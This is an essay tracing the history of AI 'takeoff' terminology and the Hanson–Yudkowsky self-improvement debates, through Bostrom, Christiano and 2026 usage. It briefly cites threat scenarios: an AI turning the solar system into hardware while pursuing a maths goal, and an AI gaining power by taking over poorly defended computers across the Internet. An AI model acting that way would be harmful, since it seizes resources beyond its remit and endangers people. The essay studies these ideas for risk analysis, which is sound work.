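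Hanson thought this rested on a mistaken view of how AI advances. Yudkowsky had described the history of the field as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures. Hanson answered that, if so, the half dozen big insights would fit on a single page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that most progress must come from many little insights that take years to accumulate. Yudkowsky had counted among the big wins EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded from it that the big wins were mostly over, and had gone on to build Cyc, a huge collection of common knowledge entered by hand.

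Yudkowsky (1998) wrote the page the same day. One of his examples was the insight behind neural networks, which was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He argued that a big insight can be brief without being easy, since the core of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He also said that Lenat was simply wrong and that Cyc had failed in its major goals. John Clark asked what would happen if progress did need a billion small insights but machines found them astronomically faster (Clark 1998). Hanson accepted that this would speed up progress, but objected that nobody had said by how much.

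I. J. Good's argument had left open whether the gains from self-improvement would shrink, and Hanson gave a reason to expect that they would. A sensible AI would try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so each later improvement would take more work. In the thread *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted. He agreed that progress would slow down at any one level of intelligence, but he compared the AI to someone on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. If the climber can reach the next rung, what matters is the whole ladder, and if not, the climber hangs there until a human gives a boost. Hanson answered that programmers also try the best ideas for new architectures first, so the same problem arises there.

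Yudkowsky (1998) then tried to settle the matter with mathematics, claiming in a forwarded message that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is false, because f(y) = 1 gives a straight line, f(y) = √y gives a parabola, and f(y) = y gives an ordinary exponential. Only a steeper function, such as f(y) = y², gives a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. The equation therefore allows steady growth, so self-improvement could also proceed gradually, one step at a time.

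Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about AI. Of the five big wins Yudkowsky listed, neural networks became the basis of today's leading systems, while Lenat's plan of entering knowledge by hand did not. But nobody could have built a 2026 system from the one-sentence summary of neural networks. Building one took decades of improvements in training methods, data and chips, which looks more like Hanson's account.

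### Benevolence as a design problem

The 1996 slogan treated the arrival of superintelligence as good in itself. In 1998 Yudkowsky still described a superintelligence as having only an "Interim Goal System", which it would drop if it found that all goals were worthless. On that view, people do not need to choose the machine's goals, because a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover for itself what is worth doing.

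In June 2001, the Singularity Institute, founded the year before and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky (2001) argued that selfishness and the tendency to abuse power are products of human evolution, so a machine need not have them. But a machine doesn't automatically share human judgement either. His example is an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everybody. People see at once that this is unfriendly, but they use complicated mental machinery to do so. An AI would need to understand that complexity too, and its designers had to make this possible.

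Yudkowsky also ruled out keeping the AI safe by limiting its intelligence or giving it false beliefs, since these methods would stop working as it improved. He thought the programmers could not rely on getting every moral question right, so he wanted an AI that could notice and correct mistakes in the philosophy they had given it.

Yudkowsky brought up the speed of takeoff when arguing that cautious AI designers should plan for more demanding conditions than they expect. In a table of assumptions, he gives the futurist's cautious choice as "Slow takeoff; months or years to transhumanity", and the designer's as "Hard takeoff; weeks or hours to superintelligence." He illustrated this approach with an example about an AI's power. An AI that stays friendly when armed with advanced nanotechnology, he reasoned, will probably stay friendly when it controls traffic, but one that is friendly when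 controlling traffic might not stay so when armed with nanotechnology.

He supports this with a rough calculation. A traffic-control AI that goes wrong endangers a few million people, while a superintelligence endangers billions, so a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should count as much as a certainty of the traffic controller. The calculation shows only that the more dangerous case deserves preparation even if it is unlikely. In the book's next section, he says he also thinks an "ultrarapid takeoff" is the most likely outcome, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

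The bridge comparison applies to the AI's internal design but not to everything around it. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments would have competing systems and could learn from failures and change the rules. A plan that assumes takeoff in hours makes no use of any of this. People who prepare only for a fast takeoff could therefore be badly unprepared for a slow one.

### Why human level might not be a resting place

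Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest version of the argument for self-improvement in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which circulated by 2002 and was printed in 2007. Most of the paper is a theory of the mind as a system of many specialised parts, and Yudkowsky blames the failures of AI on researchers who looked for one simple key to intelligence. That brings him somewhat closer to Hanson, at least about what it takes to build the first AI.

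In the last part he lists the advantages that a machine mind could have over a human one:

- Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas computer chips already performed billions of steps in sequence.
- Human programmers work like a blind painter, because they have no sense for code as they have for shapes and colours. An AI could have one.
- AIs could share memories and skills directly, and might work as one large mind instead of as a committee.
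- An AI can absorb new hardware. The part of the brain behind the forehead grew about sixfold in five million years of human evolution. At one doubling every 18 months, computers cover that distance in 3.9 years.

The last advantage is recursive self-improvement. Human culture grows faster as it accumulates, but the brains that produce it stay much the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the results also improve the mind that produces them. He says nothing known in nature works this way, so we can't use the history of human progress to predict whether such growth would be faster or slower than exponential.

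Yudkowsky also warns that seed AI is no shortcut. An early seed AI would be too stupid to contribute much, so its programmers would do nearly all the work. At a later stage, the AI would do a significant share of the work, but almost all progress would still depend on the programmers' creativity.

In 1998 the philosopher Max More doubted that AI would go quickly from human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky conceded at the time that an AI might get stuck near human level, for ten years at most. He later argued that getting stuck there would require every route to improvement to close at exactly the point that *Homo sapiens* happens to occupy, which would be "too much coincidence". In his view, humans were at no natural limit and were merely the first species clever enough to ask the question. He also dismissed "human-equivalent" AI as a chimera, because a machine's strengths would differ too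 much from people's for it ever to match them evenly.

The argument from coincidence is a good reason to think that AI won't stop at human level, but a much weaker reason to think that AI will pass it quickly. If machines overtake people at some tasks years before others, as they have so far, passing human level could take a long time. Yudkowsky has a separate reason for expecting speed, the domino effect of strong self-improvement. But he admits in the same paper that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast it would then go.

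### When AI does only part of the research

The halving series also assumes that AIs do all of the research. If they do only part of it, the part left to people limits the speedup. If AIs did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. Making the AIs' processors faster would add nothing, because people would still have to do the other half. AIs that could do more kinds of task would help. If they did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

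The fixed delays in making chips would matter less if the loop ran through software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers this case, in which ordinary improvements in AI software lead to further improvements, without any sudden jump in ability. This loop doesn't have to wait for new factories, but researchers still need computing time to train and test each model.

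Even if research became twice as fast, that alone would not confirm Yudkowsky's halving series, because the pace could then level off. In the series, the next doubling has to take half as long, and the one after that a quarter as long.

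## How "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" became standard terms

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky all had opinions about how long the change to superintelligence would take, but for years they had no shared word for that change. The word "takeoff" appeared on the Extropians list in September 1998, during the debate about Vinge's Singularity. Nobody there defined it, and the writers who later did disagreed about what it should be used to measure.

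### The mailing list in September 1998

Hal Finney pointed out that in one of Vinge's novels the Singularity seems to come from people joining their minds together, with no advanced AI involved. On 12 September Yudkowsky replied that this suited fiction, because intelligence amplification has "a relatively long takeoff time". He called amplification a two-stage cycle, in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves people. An AI that improves itself needs only one step. The surgical methods he had in mind would take years to prepare and would work properly only if they began in infancy, so each round could take twenty years while the children grew up.

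The earliest use of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" found so far is in a message from Vinge that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. Vinge divided the future into three cases "for planning purposes": no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He didn't explain the terms, so he probably expected his readers to understand them, and someone may well have used them earlier.

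In Vinge's examples, AI had a high chance of a hard takeoff, while intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive. The gentlest case was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one great organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought this had already happened, centuries ago. Damien Sullivan had made a similar case on the list three days before Vinge's post, in one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, arguing that companies and markets already produce things too complicated for any one person to understand, such as a Boeing 747.

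Vinge also ranked the possibilities by likelihood. The most likely, he thought, was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", which would arise from huge numbers of small, networked computers. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complicated software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. Some later definitions of a hard takeoff would exclude his top-ranked scenario, because they require the takeoff to happen in one place.

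About half an hour after forwarding Vinge's message, Hanson stopped trying to get an argument about speed from him. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast the changes would come, but that these were "not part of his concept of 'singularity'". Hanson meant this as a complaint, since he had spent ten days criticising the Singularity partly on the grounds that economic growth had never been that fast. But with the terms "hard" and "soft" from Vinge's message, people could agree that superintelligence was coming and argue separately about how long the transition would last.

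### A replacement for "Singularity"

Vinge defined the two terms in a talk seven years later. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might not even agree on when it began and ended (Vinge, 2005). A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors. These definitions leave a large gap, because a transition of six months is neither soft nor hard. They also combine speed with lack of warning, which can occur separately, since a three-day takeoff could follow a decade of clear warnings.

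Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, but one heading in his talk calls it "a Very Bad Thing". He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, which people can't plan for, and imagined it as the side effect of an innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race. Good had warned in 1958 about machines near the "critical size", and had wanted to lengthen the transition for much the same reason. Vinge hoped for intelligence amplification, which might let researchers keep up with events even if it didn't slow those events down.

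By then people were growing tired of the word "Singularity". The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton had asked for a replacement in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defended the word in a September 2004 comment on that piece. He argued that a "hard takeoff" would come close to the word's mathematical meaning, and that people might look back on "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed".

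Templeton's post *Better word than "singularity"*, whose first comments date from March 2008, proposed "The Takeoff" as a replacement. He objected that "singularity" misleads people who know mathematics and means nothing to everyone else. "Takeoff" at least suggests leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration, and he chose it because students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. One reader found the word too bland, and Templeton agreed that this was its main fault. The term caught on, though mostly as a name for the transition, and "singularity" remained in use.

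On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to forget the word "Singularity" and describes Good's "intelligence explosion" instead. He says that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when his institute was founded, and that his subject has little to do with the steady improvement of computer chips. People were using "Singularity" for almost any rapid technological change, whereas "intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism.

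### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Its foreword defines "foom", a word that imitates the sound of an explosion, as generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. But much of the debate was about where the improvement would happen.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and his team never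 became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, the same objection he had made in 1998.

The example is good, but Engelbart's tools left his team's minds unchanged, so his failure is much weaker evidence about the strong self-improvement Yudkowsky meant.

When Hanson listed the conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky commented that the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Locality is a third property of a takeoff, besides duration and abruptness. A takeoff is local if one project leaves the rest of the world behind, and global if everybody's systems improve together. Either kind could be quick. If ideas leak and competitors copy each other within days, even a takeoff lasting a month might be global.

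In *Hard Takeoff*, published on 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either peter out or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He also described ways progress might jump. For example, an AI that would need fifty years to finish its planned improvements on a thousand processors might suddenly gain far more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the Internet.

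In 1998 Yudkowsky had claimed that the curve must be "either flat or sharp", and the keyhole is a more cautious version of that claim. One reader pointed out that the post's equation, dy/dt = my, doesn't support the keyhole claim. The solution doubles every (ln 2)/m years, and m can have any value. If m is 0.35, for example, y doubles about every two years. The equation doesn't define a boundary between soft and hard takeoff.

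Yudkowsky gave a better argument in the comments. He said he was only predicting that AI would miss the human timescale, which is a narrow target, much as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. If a takeoff could last anything from a minute to a million years, with every tenfold range equally likely, the chance of it lasting between one year and a hundred would be about 17%, because that period covers two of the nearly twelve tenfold ranges.

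But the beginning of the process is tied to the human timescale because, as a reader called Phil replied, people would do all the early work and the AI would depend on the human economy for a while afterwards. Phil also took "hard takeoff" to mean a takeoff without warning, and thought people might get years of warning if an AI first had to be able to rewrite a textbook on AI.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, to explain the disagreement. Each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, but it doubled only every two minutes because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If the reactor had reached the same k without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The value of k determines whether a process runs away, but its speed also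 depends on the delays.

Yudkowsky used this picture to distinguish three outcomes for AI. With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which the world economy speeds up gradually, roughly as he took Hanson to expect. He reserved "intelligence explosion" for a k well above 1 without long delays, and said people sometimes call this scenario a "hard takeoff" or "AI-go-FOOM". Good's phrase therefore implied a fast takeoff in this scheme, although Good's own argument had left the speed open.

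LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the same blog, combined all these meanings. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability over "minutes, days, or months". This raised the limit for a hard takeoff from Vinge's 100 hours to months. It also excluded the hard takeoff he thought most likely in 1998, which involved a worldwide network, unless such a network counts as local.

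### Slow, moderate and fast

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, and avoided the terms "hard" and "soft". According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had used "months or years" to describe a slow takeoff.

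Bostrom also gave a simple formula, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI improves itself, and its effort rises in step with its intelligence, the formula becomes a case of Yudkowsky's 1998 equation, and the shape of the curve depends on how recalcitrance changes. The formula organises the dispute well, but both quantities must be estimated before anyone can use it to calculate whether a takeoff would take days or decades.

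Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, changed the meaning of "slow" again. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson, who expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. He expected the continuous acceleration, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world.

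His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before that one year begins, since otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would pass. Few people outside the field would call this slow, because doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times as fast as the world economy grows now.

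An advantage of the test is that economists could check it. But it measures AI's effect on the economy, and AI itself might behave differently, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 0.3 units of output and everything else produces 100. AI's output grows tenfold every year and the rest grows by 3%.

| Year | Output from AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
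| 0 | 0.3 | 100 | 100.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 103 | 106 |
| 2 | 30 | 106.1 | 136.1 |
| 3 | 300 | 109.3 | 409.3 |

AI's growth is perfectly regular, but the total rises by only about a third in the first two years and then triples in a single year. This takeoff is therefore not slow by Christiano's test.

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in terms of computing power, thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected progress to be gradual but very fast, with about three years between AIs that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AIs within another year.

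Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, went further and argued that a "slow" takeoff might well reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. Suppose that in one world AI speeds up research a little more each year, and superintelligence arrives after eight years. In another, AI is useless for research until year fifteen and then reaches superintelligence in a week, seven years later than in the slow takeoff. Raemon feared policymakers would hear "slow" and think they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or a return to "soft" and "hard".

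The readers who replied agreed on little. One cared most about duration and noted that a smooth takeoff could still be short. Another thought the important difference was whether the takeoff would be concentrated in a single AI, company or country. A third said that "slow" meant more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Somebody suggested just naming the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff".

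The differences are easiest to see with an example. Suppose that AI passes smoothly from human level to superintelligence in eighteen months.

| Definition | Start | End | What counts | The eighteen-month case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Start of the transition, perhaps disputed | End of the transition, perhaps disputed | Duration and lack of warning | Nearer to soft |
| *Hard Takeoff*, 2008 | An AI improving itself | No fixed point | Whether growth misses the human timescale | Probably soft |
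| LessWrong Wiki | General AI | A much more powerful AI | Duration, abruptness and concentration | Unclear |
| Bostrom, 2014, in AI Impacts | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Duration | Moderate |
| Christiano, 2018 | A four-year doubling of world output | A one-year doubling | Abruptness, in economic terms | Depends on earlier growth |
| Raemon, 2024 | No fixed point | No fixed point | Abruptness | Smooth |
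| A reply to Raemon | No fixed point | No fixed point | Concentration in one project or country | Depends on who has the AI |

The case is unclear under the wiki's definition because eighteen months could count as "months" or as "years", and because a smooth change isn't abrupt. One commenter on Raemon's post also estimated eighteen months for Christiano's "slow" takeoff. The commenter treated it as an industrial revolution a hundred times as fast, and divided 150 years by 100. Another thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years.

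Naming the unit is the best of these suggestions, provided people also name the start and the end. "Eighteen months from human-level AI to superintelligence" is longer than "soft takeoff", but much harder to misunderstand.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

The old pairs of terms are all still in use. LessWrong's current *AI Takeoff* page treats "slow" and "fast" as synonyms for "soft" and "hard", which leaves no category for Bostrom's moderate takeoff. Researchers also add qualifiers, as in Forethought's "software intelligence explosion".

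Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most disagreement about the danger of AI is still about takeoff speed. She says takeoff is classically defined as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but calls both of those terms "very slippery". People who expect AGI very soon often mean a milder version of it, which makes their predicted takeoff longer. If two people both expect superintelligence in 2032, but one expects AGI in 2027 and the other in 2031, the first predicts a five-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff, even though they might agree about what each machine will be able to do.

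Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate its physical supply chain, including factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* defines "no takeoff" as the belief that economic growth will never speed up to a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year. This is close to the first case on Vinge's 1998 list, though he was thinking of intelligence, not output.

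Some people at the AI companies speak as if the takeoff has already begun. In his newsletter *Import AI 473* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark refers to uncertainty about "the next phase of the AI takeoff". By Bostrom's definition, a takeoff can't begin until AI has reached human level across the board. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, referred to the mechanism instead, writing in September that the growth of AI's abilities might extend to recursive self-improvement, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *迎接被深度“去权”的未来*, 2026).

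Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", has spread the most widely. In mid-November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay did not call for slowing down. The essay's Chinese term, 智能爆发, is looser than Good's. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which need not involve machines designing better machines.
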